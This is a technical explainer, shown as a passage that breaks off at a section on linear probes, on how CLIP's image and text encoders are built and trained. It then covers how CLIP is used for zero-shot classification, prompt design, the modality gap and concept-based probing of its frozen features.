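# CLIP as a frozen feature extractor and zero-shot probe, and why its internal mechanisms matter

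## How CLIP is built and trained

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for a picture and an unrelated caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and released the weights, the numbers the networks learned in training, but not the training data.

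Much of CLIP's influence comes from people who use it without training it further. They keep the weights fixed, which makes it a "frozen" encoder, and build on the vectors it produces. Some sort images by comparing them with written descriptions. Others pass the image features to another model, such as a chatbot that accepts pictures, or use CLIP to label what the units of a different network respond to. *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the perceptual part of a language-model agent, partly because it runs on standard hardware. A quirk of the image encoder can therefore affect many other systems. Researchers can look for quirks by feeding in images and scoring the output, or by tracing which parts of the network produced that output, which requires some knowledge of those parts.

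### From pixels to the image vector

OpenAI trained eight image encoders. Five were ResNets, an older design built on convolutions, and three were vision transformers. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) notes that nearly all later CLIP-style encoders use the transformer.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares called patches. In ViT-L/14, the largest of OpenAI's three CLIP vision transformers, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each patch is 14 by 14, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds another learned vector that represents the patch's place in the grid, since otherwise nothing would distinguish the top left corner from the bottom right. The result is a patch token. The network appends one extra token to the 256 patch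 tokens, the class token, which has the same learned starting value for every image.

These 257 tokens pass through 24 layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of 16 attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors from every token, a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head multiplies the query of *i* with the key of every token *j*, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

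$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the short vectors, which is 64 in ViT-L/14. Every token, whether a patch or the class token, can use information from every other token. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) calls this full attention.

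The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It maps the token to a wider hidden layer, applies a simple non-linear function there, and maps the result back to 1,024 numbers. The units of the hidden layer are called neurons.

Neither part overwrites a token. Each adds its output to what the token already holds:

$$x \leftarrow x+\text{Attention}(x),\qquad x \leftarrow x+\text{MLP}(x)$$

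Each token has a running sum, called the residual stream, to which the attention block and MLP in each layer add their outputs. The network first rescales the input to the attention block and to the MLP, a step called layer normalisation. After the last layer, the class token equals its starting value plus 24 contributions from attention and 24 from the MLPs, and each attention contribution is a sum over 16 heads. To find where something in the output came from, we can examine these terms one by one. The class token starts with no information about the image, and the MLPs never mix tokens, so all the image information it ends with came through attention heads.

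The network then keeps only the class token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix that turns its 1,024 numbers into 768. The result is the image vector, which lies in the joint space where CLIP compares images with texts. CLIP does not use the final states of the patch tokens to compute this vector, and OpenAI's training never optimises them directly.

The versions differ in size, as Radford and colleagues list them:

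| Image encoder | Patches | Layers | Heads per layer | Width of a token | Dimensions of the joint space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 12 | 12 | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 768 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 576 | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 768 |

The last row is ViT-L/14 after one additional pass through the data at a higher resolution.

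### The text encoder

The text encoder is also a transformer, but a smaller one. It lower-cases the text, splits it into word pieces (tokens) from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and passes at most 76 of them through 12 layers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every text ends with a marker, which can therefore attend to all the words. CLIP normalises the marker's final state and projects it into the joint space to produce the text vector.

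Radford and colleagues used one-way attention in the text encoder so that they could later start from an existing language model or add a language-modelling objective, though they did neither. When they scaled CLIP up, they made the text encoder wider but no deeper, because they had found that performance depended less on its capacity than on the image encoder's.

### Why OpenAI trained on matching

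OpenAI first trained an image network and a text transformer to predict each image's caption word for word, before turning to matching. The networks learned slowly because the text that accompanies a picture online may be a description, a comment or something only loosely related, and its exact wording is mostly unpredictable from the pixels.

The CLIP team compared training objectives by how quickly each model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without training on its labels. A simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"), learned three times faster than a transformer that predicted the exact caption. The team then kept the bag-of-words text encoding but replaced prediction with a contrastive objective, which requires only that the model pick out the right caption from a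 set. This model learned four times faster again, or about twelve times faster than the transformer. The measure may have favoured the contrastive objective, since recognising a category from its name is also a matching task, and a comparison on another skill might have come out differently.

Radford and colleagues trace CLIP's training objective to earlier work on learning similarities and, most directly, to ConVIRT, a system for medical images and their reports. CLIP is a simplified version of ConVIRT trained on far more data.

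### The contrastive loss

Training proceeds in batches of *N* image-text pairs. The encoders produce *N* image vectors and *N* text vectors, and the model computes the cosine similarity *s* between every image *i* and every text *j*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The right pairs lie on the diagonal of the resulting table. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

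$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image *i*, out of all *N* captions. The right-hand term is the logarithm of the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption *i*, out of all *N* images. The loss is called symmetric because it weights both directions equally.

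An invented batch of two pairs, a dog and a bicycle, is enough to see it work:

| | Caption "dog" | Caption "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Image of the bicycle | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With the temperature τ set to 0.07, the bicycle image's correct caption has a score of exp(0.25/0.07) ≈ 35.6 and the wrong one has a score of exp(0.20/0.07) ≈ 17.4. The correct caption therefore gets a probability of 35.6/53.0, or about 0.67. For the dog image, the correct caption gets about 0.95. Down the columns, which compare each caption with both images, the correct image gets a probability of 0.81 for the "dog" caption and 0.90 for the "bicycle" caption. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, about 0.20. Giving both options equal probability every time would produce a loss of 0.69.

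Training then adjusts the weights to raise the two diagonal numbers and lower the other two. Most of the learning comes from wrong pairs with relatively high scores. The bicycle image and the "dog" caption score 0.20, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that number is a little over three times as large as the gradient for the wrong pair at 0.10.

The temperature sets how sharply a difference in similarity turns into a difference in probability. At a temperature of 1, the same table would give a loss of about 0.63, hardly better than guessing. Similarities range from −1 to 1, so at that temperature, in a real batch with 32,768 options, even a caption that scored 1 while all the others scored −1 would get a probability of about 0.0002. OpenAI started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it along with the weights, but kept it from going below 0.01 because training became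 unstable there.

The loss also depends only on the differences between the numbers in the table, so adding 0.5 to all of them leaves it unchanged. A similarity of 0.25 therefore has no fixed meaning in CLIP, and the similarity of a correct pair need not be close to 1.

The loss rewards telling a caption from the others in its batch. Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a small, randomly created recognition test with 32,768 classes and one example of each. If only one caption in the batch mentions a dog, an image vector that encodes the dog's presence is enough to identify that caption, and also encoding the dog's colour, position or number of legs barely lowers the loss. Such details help only when another caption in the batch would otherwise be hard to rule out. The loss also has no term for how the model arrived at the match or where in the image the evidence was.

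Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first tried using CLIP's own vectors to find duplicate images in their data. Pictures of different objects that people would describe alike, such as two soccer balls, had almost perfect similarity, while two copies of one image with fine texture, such as fur, could be surprisingly dissimilar if different software had resized them. These results are roughly what one should expect from an objective in which captions alone determine what counts as the same. The researchers had to train a separate network to detect duplicates.

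A larger batch contains more near misses, so it should be a harder and more instructive test, but in practice the gain looks modest. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) doubled the batch from about 32,000 pairs to 64,000 and gained 0.6 points on ImageNet. This also doubled the number of examples seen in training, so the gain can't all be attributed to batch size. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) varied the batch size from 32,000 to about 88,000 as a control and saw differences of only 0.2 to 0.5%.

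### The data and the cost

In 2020 no public collection of captioned images was large enough for this plan. The carefully labelled collections held about 100,000 photographs each. YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million photographs from Flickr, shrank to 15 million after OpenAI removed images whose titles were file names or camera settings, or whose text was not in English.

So the team built its own collection of 400 million pairs. They drew up 500,000 queries from words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database. They then searched for pairs whose text contained one of the queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. This cap limits the share of a few popular subjects, which appear in enormous numbers of pictures in raw web data. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and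 colleagues, 2025) describes the rule as an algorithm that keeps every pair for a concept with fewer than 20,000 matches and samples from the pairs for more common concepts, so a concept with two million matches keeps about one pair in a hundred.

The choice of training images affects what the encoder learns. Radford and colleagues trained one small ResNet version of CLIP on the filtered Flickr photographs and another on an equally large sample of their own data, then fitted simple classifiers to the features of each. Averaged over many datasets, the Flickr version scored 65.5% and the other 66.6%. The Flickr version did better on birds, a popular subject for photographs (47.4% to 35.3%), but worse on makes of car (31.4% to 50.3%). They speculate that each collection has more images of some subjects than the other.

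Training went through the 400 million pairs 32 times in batches of 32,768, which took about 390,000 steps. Each step involved about a billion similarities, of which 32,768 were for matching image-text pairs. OpenAI started both encoders from random weights, and the only change it made to the images was a random square crop. ViT-L/14 took 12 days to train on 256 V100 graphics processors. The largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 V100s, more than three times as much processor time, but the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 was the best model.

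### The family

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) observes that most later work has kept the two encoders and changed the data, the loss or the architecture. The name "CLIP" now covers many models, and results for one do not necessarily hold for another.

For OpenCLIP, an open retraining of CLIP, Cherti and colleagues used OpenAI's transformer designs, added larger ones (ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14), and trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, public collections of 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Although the architecture was the same and the training recipe nearly so, the two sets of models improved at different rates. Each tenfold increase in computing cut the ImageNet error by about 31% for OpenAI's models and about 22% for OpenCLIP's, while OpenCLIP improved faster at finding the right image for a caption. Cherti and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which is reasonable,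 though the comparison includes only three OpenAI models.

OpenCLIP is also not fully independent of OpenAI, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which image-text pairs to keep. Chuang and colleagues liken training on the filtered data to learning from CLIP as a teacher. If researchers find the same peculiarity in an OpenAI model and an OpenCLIP model, the filter may explain some of the agreement.

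Google's SigLIP, from 2023, changed the loss. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that SigLIP replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of image and text in the batch, asking whether the two belong together. The dog and bicycle batch would yield four questions, two answered yes and two answered no. The captions no longer compete for a share of probability, and the absolute level of a similarity now matters.

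SigLIP 2 keeps this loss and adds others. A decoder, a text-producing network that Google did not release, is trained alongside the encoder to write captions from the patch tokens and to give the coordinates of objects that a phrase describes. For the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns to reproduce the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full image, given only a partial view or an image with half the patches masked. These additions train the patch tokens directly, which OpenAI's training did not do. SigLIP 2 uses an attention layer to pool the patch tokens into the image vector, instead of a class token. Its training data come from WebLI, an undisclosed Google collection of 10 billion images.

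For Meta's MetaCLIP 2, Chuang and colleagues kept as close as they could to OpenAI's architecture and loss but changed the data. They extended the query lists and the balancing rule to more than 300 languages, with a separate cap for each. According to the conference slides for *MetaCLIP 2*, the dataset has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English. Adding the other languages made English performance worse in a model the size of ViT-L/14 but improved it in the larger ViT-H/14, from 80.5% to 81.3% on ImageNet.

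Perception Encoder, also from Meta, keeps the contrastive loss but changes the architecture and training. Bolya and colleagues start training on small images and raise the resolution in stages, change the optimiser and the handling of positions, and pool the tokens with an attention layer while keeping the class token. They then train the encoder further on 22 million videos with synthetic captions. They report that the best features for many purposes come from the middle of the network rather than its end.

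Google's *TIPSv2* (2026) trains each patch token to align with text, which helps with tasks such as outlining an object from its name. *OpenVision 2* removes the text encoder and the contrastive loss and trains on captioning alone. It roughly matches its contrastive predecessor on tests of models that combine images and language, with much less training compute. OpenAI had found captioning a slower way to learn, but it measured how well models recognised categories from their names. *OpenVision 2* can't be compared on that measure because, without a text encoder, it has no joint space in which to match images to names.

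Newer encoders outperform OpenAI's 2021 CLIP, but by less than one might expect after five years. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 frozen encoders to each of three small language models and averaged the results over eleven tests. The SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families ranked highest. With Qwen2.5, one of the language models, the best SigLIP 2 encoder scored 55.0 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 49.8. Part of that gap is due to resolution, since the SigLIP 2 encoder used 512-pixel images and OpenAI's used 224-pixel ones. A SigLIP 2 encoder at 224 pixels scored about 53, and MetaCLIP 2's ViT-L/14, with the same resolution and patch size as OpenAI's, scored 49.5.

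## Classifying images with text prompts

After training, CLIP can score how well any text matches any image. Zero-shot classification uses these scores to sort images into categories without labelled examples for the task. The user writes a prompt for each category, such as "A photo of a cat." The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the image. The predicted category is the one whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector.

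To turn the similarities into probabilities, the user multiplies them by a scale, which is one divided by the training temperature, and applies the same formula as in the contrastive loss. With *x* for the image vector and *t* for the text vectors, all rescaled to length one, the probability of category *c* is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(100\;x\cdot t_c)}{\sum_k \exp(100\;x\cdot t_k)}$$

The scale of 100 corresponds to OpenAI's minimum temperature of 0.01. An invented picture with three prompts gives these numbers:

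| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Probability | Probability without "cat" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.27 | 88% | |
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.25 | 12% | 99% |
| "A photo of a car." | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

At this scale, every 0.01 of similarity multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the cat prompt's lead of 0.02 becomes odds of about seven to one. If the user deletes "cat" from the list, the probability of "dog" rises from 12% to 99%, although the picture's similarity to the dog prompt hasn't changed. The probabilities only compare the listed prompts with one another, and there is no option for "none of these", so a picture of a teapot would also get one of the three labels, perhaps with high confidence.

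Because SigLIP is trained on yes-or-no judgments, it can score each text independently of the other candidates. However, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people typically compute SigLIP's class probabilities over the whole list of candidates, so these probabilities depend on the list just as CLIP's do.

### How text becomes a linear classifier

The similarity *x*·*t* is a weighted sum of the image vector's coordinates, with the text vector's coordinates as the weights. A linear classifier computes the same kind of sum, but its weights normally come from training on labelled images. In CLIP, the text encoder produces them from a description. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the text encoder as a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another model. For ImageNet's thousand categories and ViT-L/14, the weights form a 1,000-by-768 table. The user computes this table once, stores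 it, and no longer needs the text encoder.

The resulting classifier has no bias term, the constant that an ordinary linear classifier can learn to make a category more or less likely for every image. It also compares the image vector with only one direction per category. If the vectors for photographs and drawings of cats point in quite different directions, a single text vector cannot align closely with both.

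### The results of 2021

OpenAI's best CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, put 76.2% of ImageNet's photographs into the right category. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, which had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The right category was among CLIP's five highest-scoring categories for 95% of the photographs. An earlier zero-shot system, Visual N-Grams, had reached 11.5% in 2017, but with a much smaller model and a tenth of the data.

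Radford and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on ResNet-50's features for each of 27 datasets, using all the labels, and compared it with zero-shot CLIP. CLIP did better on 16 of them. It led by more than 20 points on makes of car and dishes of food, but trailed by more than 10 on flowers and types of aircraft. Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data and ImageNet cover these subjects unequally. CLIP did noticeably better on actions in videos, perhaps because captions contain verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are nouns.

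CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Most people could not detect the tumours either, but they can count objects and read traffic signs.

Because ResNet-50 and CLIP have different image features, this comparison can't isolate what the text contributes. To measure that, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's features and fitted linear classifiers (linear probes) to a few labelled images per category. Averaged over 20 datasets, the zero-shot classifier matched a probe fitted to four images per category, and on ImageNet it matched one fitted to 16. The number of labelled images per category a probe needed to match the zero-shot classifier varied by dataset, from less than one for flowers and one set of satellite pictures to an estimated 184, with a median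 of 5.4.

Classification can work better with a text prompt and no example images than with one example image, because the prompt names the intended category. Without the word "dog", a single photograph of a dog on a sofa could equally be an example of a sofa, a living room or the colour brown.

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, derive this exchange rate from a simple statistical model. Suppose that the image vectors of a category scatter around an unknown centre with variance σ², and that the text vector misses the same centre by an error with variance τ². With *n* labelled images whose average is *x̄*, the best estimate of the centre is

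$$\hat m=\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The name counts as κ extra labelled images. If κ is 4, the text gets half the weight when there are four labelled images and a fifth when there are sixteen. Bensaid and colleagues measured values of about 4 to 8 for CLIP-style models. In the formula, κ depends on how tightly the encoder packs each category as well as on how good the text is. Tighter packing means a smaller σ², so each labelled image locates the centre better and the name replaces fewer of them. The model assumes that images scatter equally in every direction, which is a considerable simplification.

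### The wording of the prompts

A bare category name often makes a poor prompt. ImageNet has one category for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" doesn't distinguish them. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the word alone could also mean an athlete. Single-word captions are also rare in CLIP's training data, where most texts are sentences. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points just by putting each name into the template "A photo of a {label}."

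They gained another 3.5 points by using 80 templates, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaging each category's 80 text vectors into one. Cherti and colleagues, who follow the same procedure for OpenCLIP, then rescale the average to length one. Classifying an image takes no more computation than with one template, because the averaging is done once, in advance. A plausible explanation for the gain is that each template shifts the text vector in its own direction, such as towards pictures of large or small things, and averaging largely cancels these shifts while preserving the category.

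Some templates describe the dataset. Adding "a type of pet" helped with pets, "a satellite photo of" helped with satellite images, and quotation marks around the target text helped when the task was to read it. Zero-shot classification may therefore use a person's knowledge of the task, even though it uses no labelled images. Across 36 datasets, the combination of better prompts and averaging over several prompts added almost five points, about as much as quadrupling the computing power. Results in two papers could differ by two or three points entirely because of their prompts.

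### Scores since 2021

The best open models now score about nine points higher on ImageNet than OpenAI's did. The newer figures in this table come from Cherti and colleagues for OpenCLIP and from Bolya and colleagues for the 2025 models:

| Model | Year | Image resolution | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 336 | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2022 | 224 | 78.0% |
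| Perception Encoder L | 2025 | 336 | 83.5% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 2025 | 384 | 85.0% |
| Perception Encoder G | 2025 | 448 | 85.4% |

Perception Encoder L has the same number of layers, width, patch size and resolution as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, so its lead of 7.3 points can't come from a larger image transformer. It also has a larger text encoder, and Meta trained it on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then distilled it from the G model.

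These figures had changed little by 2026. *TIPSv2* (April 2026) still ranks Perception Encoder G first in its ImageNet comparison and reports 80.7% for its own largest model, which Google optimised for a wider range of tasks. *GoldiCLIP* (March 2026) also treats SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder as the state of the art. Google's proprietary CoCa had already scored 86.3% in 2022, but with the help of an internal image collection that Bolya and colleagues think was probably tuned for ImageNet.

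ImageNet is also becoming less useful for measuring further improvements in accuracy, because some of its labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) used a version with cleaner labels alongside the original, and found SigLIP 2 the most accurate of the image-text models they compared.

Progress looks larger on a broader set of tasks. Bensaid and colleagues averaged zero-shot accuracy over eleven datasets and got 65.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 79.7% for the Perception Encoder of the same size and 83.8% for Perception Encoder L. Rare categories seem to need a lot of data. In *GoldiCLIP*'s comparison, a CLIP model trained on 30 million images scored 50.0% on ImageNet but only 5.7% on types of aircraft, while the smallest Perception Encoder scored 78.4% and 57.0%. The two models differ in many ways, but a text encoder is unlikely to produce good classifier weights for an aircraft whose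 name rarely appeared in its training data.

### The modality gap

In CLIP's joint space, all the image vectors lie in one region and all the text vectors in another, with no overlap. Even a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" do not end up close together. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) was the first paper to describe this separation, which it called the modality gap. A modality is a kind of data, such as images or text.

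Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined CLIP and SigLIP encoders on several datasets and found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. A vector's position along that direction was enough to tell images from texts without error. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference between the averages does not fully explain the mismatch between image and text vectors, which also involves information specific to images or to texts.

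The contrastive loss does little to prevent a gap, since it depends only on differences between similarities. If we ignore the rescaling of vectors to length one, adding the same vector *d* to every text vector changes an image vector *x*'s similarity with every caption by the same amount, *x*·*d*. The half of the loss for matching each image to a caption therefore doesn't change, and the half for matching each caption to an image changes only to the extent that images differ in *x*·*d*. This explains why the loss permits a gap, but not how one arises.

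Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues observed that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so two such networks produce two separate cones. They argue that training preserves this separation. But in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) started training without a gap and one still emerged. They also found evidence that the contrastive loss can narrow an existing gap. They attribute the gap to an imbalance of information, since a caption mentions only a small part of what its picture contains. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim and colleagues (2024) removed the previously proposed causes in an idealised setting, still found a gap after training, and concluded that contrastive training itself produces it. Other proposed causes, reviewed in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*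 (2025), include mismatched pairs in the data, the temperature and insufficient training.

More recently, *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, the starting weights and the dynamics of the loss together lead to a gap. Several different conditions could each be enough to produce a gap, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Small experiments can show which conditions are sufficient, but not which one produced the gap in OpenAI's model, whose training data remain private. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that a mechanistic understanding of how the gap emerges is still missing.

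For someone reading a similarity score, the cause matters less than the effect. Sharma and Saxena split the score into the part along the gap direction and the rest:

$$x\cdot t = x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\beta_x\beta_t$$

Here β is a vector's coordinate along the gap direction, and *x*⊥ and *t*⊥ are the two vectors with that component removed. In an invented example, a picture has β = 0.5 and a prompt has β = −0.5, so the second term is −0.25. If the dot product of *x*⊥ and *t*⊥ is 0.52, the total similarity is only 0.27. A similarity of 0.27 is therefore not a poor match, and it does not mean there is a 27% probability that the picture shows a cat.

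This offset would cancel out of the comparison if all prompts had the same β, but they do not. Another prompt with β = −0.52 would score a further 0.01 lower with the same picture, and with any other picture at the same position. At a scale of 100, that difference divides the prompt's odds by 2.7. In effect, the classifier has a bias for or against each category, although this bias was not fitted to any data.

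Sharma and Saxena tested how much this matters by subtracting the average image vector's component along the gap direction from every image vector. This changed 27% of the predictions, averaged over three encoders and five datasets. It corrected 5.8% of all predictions and made 7.8% wrong that had been right, so accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. The bias evidently carries some useful information as well as noise. Subtracting each modality's whole average vector from its own vectors, which also changes other directions, improved accuracy by about 2.5 points. Closing the gap can therefore help or hurt accuracy depending on the method, which may be why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions.

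The gap matters most when a search covers both images and texts. The gap direction tends to sort results by modality first and relevance second, so an image query could rank unrelated pictures above the caption that describes it. Similarities between two images are not on the same scale as similarities between an image and a text.

### Prompts as measuring instruments

Since a text vector acts as the weights of a linear classifier, a prompt can name any property, not just one of a set of categories, and its similarity with the image vector serves as a measure of that property. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, treat prompts as linear probes that need no training. A prompt such as "A photo of a person" has to work whatever else is in the picture. They prove, for an idealised setting, that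 this requires each concept to add its own component to the image vector, at right angles to those of other concepts. They find this structure only partially in CLIP and SigLIP, so the measure of one property can shift when another property changes.

A concept bottleneck classifier builds on such readings to make decisions that people can inspect. The designer, or nowadays a language model, lists concepts such as "striped fur" or "long whiskers". CLIP scores each picture against every concept, and a second linear classifier learns to predict the category from those scores alone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space*, write the score for category *y* as

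$$\text{score}_y = w_y\,C\,f$$

where *f* is the image vector, each row of *C* is the text vector of one concept, and *w<sub>y</sub>* holds the learned weights. Someone who wants to know why the system chose "tiger" can look up which concepts had high scores and large weights.

The explanation from a classifier that matches images to text descriptions may still be unsatisfactory. Zhang and colleagues observe that such classifiers can recognise a tiger by the description "jungle", or a dish by a description of its smell, which a photograph can't show. They therefore describe every category under the same headings, such as colour, shape and texture, and count only the tiger's own descriptions towards "tiger". This keeps the word "jungle" out of the decision, but the jungle in the picture may still affect the score for "orange fur with black stripes".

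In the formula, the product *w<sub>y</sub>C* is a single vector of weights on *f*. In a joint space of 768 dimensions, 768 concepts with linearly independent text vectors are enough to build any such vector. A bottleneck with thousands of concepts can therefore reproduce any linear classifier on the image vector, whatever the concepts mean, so its accuracy is not evidence that the concepts' names are right. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that on eight datasets, large sets of attributes written by a language model performed almost the same as random words. They then searched for small sets that still worked, and 32 attributes came close to the accuracy of thousands in distinguishing 200 species of bird. A classifier limited to 32 attribute scores can't reproduce every linear classifier on the image vector, but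 its accuracy still doesn't prove that each score measures what its name suggests.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses prompts to name neurons in other networks. It needs a large set of unlabeled pictures and a list of words. The researcher runs the pictures through the network under study and records how strongly a given neuron responds to each. CLIP then scores every picture against every word. The neuron's label is the word whose scores across the pictures best match the neuron's responses. If a neuron responds mainly to pictures that score high with "striped", its label will be "striped".

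The preferred way of comparing the patterns discounts words that fit most pictures, which would otherwise tend to score high with everything. Oikarinen and Weng checked the method on neurons in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for a known category, but inner neurons have no known correct labels to check against. The method labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes. It can only return words from its list, and if stripes and grassland always occur together in the pictures, it can't show which of them drives the neuron. Other researchers have used similar text labels for the attention heads inside CLIP itself.

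### The random-word result

Before Yan and colleagues' experiment, Menon and Vondrick (2022) had proposed a simpler way to use descriptions, without any learned weights. They asked a language model what features distinguish each category, added each feature to the category's name, and averaged the image's similarities with the resulting prompts. A waffle might get the prompt "waffle, which has a round shape". Accuracy improved, and the features that matched an image seemed to explain why it was classified as it was.

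In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this by replacing the descriptions with random words and strings of characters while keeping the category names. On many datasets the gains were comparable to those from real descriptions. CLIP can't have been checking the picture for a round shape when the added text was random, so most of the improvement must have another source. That source may be averaging, as with the 80 templates. Every prompt for a waffle contains the word "waffle", but each random addition changes the text vector in a different way, and averaging the vectors reduces the effect of any one wording.

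In the same paper, Roth and colleagues found that a language model can help in a different way, by supplying the broader topic of a dataset, such as food, which also resolves ambiguous names. This does make use of meaning, but the phrase "a type of pet" already provided the same kind of information in 2021.

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) argue more directly that descriptions help. They selected descriptions that distinguish a category from the ones CLIP is likely to confuse it with. These still improved accuracy on seven datasets in an evaluation designed to remove the averaging effect. "Has a round shape" doesn't help distinguish a waffle from a pancake, so a generic list of features may fail for reasons that have little to do with CLIP.

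Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the problem is CLIP's image vector, which captures fine details poorly. They train additional inputs to the image encoder, one for each attribute, to draw those details out. If they are right, a good description can fail because it mentions a feature that the image vector barely encodes.

These replies show that the content of a description can matter, but not that it did in any given system. An easy control is to replace the description with random words of similar length. Unless the real description performs better than the random words, an explanation that names a matched feature means little.

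### What a high text score says about the image vector

A high score means either that the image vector points further in the direction of the prompt's vector than other images' vectors do, or that the image matches this prompt better than it matches the other prompts. The two comparisons can disagree, because a prompt that tends to score high on all images may outscore the other prompts even on an image that scores below average for that prompt. Anyone using a single prompt to detect a property should compare an image's score with the scores of images that lack the property.

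Even the highest-scoring prompt accounts for little of the image vector. When both vectors have length one, the square of their cosine is the share of the image vector's squared length that lies along the text vector. For a cosine of 0.27, that is about 7%. The remaining 93% includes the offset from the modality gap and everything else about the picture that is encoded in the vector.

The score also doesn't show what in the picture produced it. An image may match "tiger" because of the animal, the jungle behind it or the word "tiger" on a sign, and the score could be identical in all three cases. An image of a blue cube and a red sphere can score high against "a red cube and a blue sphere". Separating these possibilities requires changing the picture or tracing the score back through the encoder.

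A low score is even weaker evidence, because a poor prompt may have caused it. Radford and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same image features using full sets of labels, and on most datasets these beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25 points. The features therefore contained information about the categories that prompting with the category names did not extract.

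## Taking frozen features out of CLIP

A user who has labelled images can train a small model on vectors from the frozen image encoder instead of writing prompts. The image vector is often the most convenient choice because it summarises the whole picture and can also be compared with text. However, ViT-L/14 produces this vector by projecting the class token from 1,024 numbers to 768, which discards at least 256 independent directions. Users who don't need to compare images with text may therefore prefer the class token before this projection.

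Patch tokens suit tasks that depend on location or small details, since there is one for each square of the image. Every layer outputs a new version of them, so ViT-L/14 has 24 versions of each of its 256 patch tokens. The text encoder produces a state for every text token as well as the text vector.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen features. If *h* is the feature vector of an image, the probability of category *c* is

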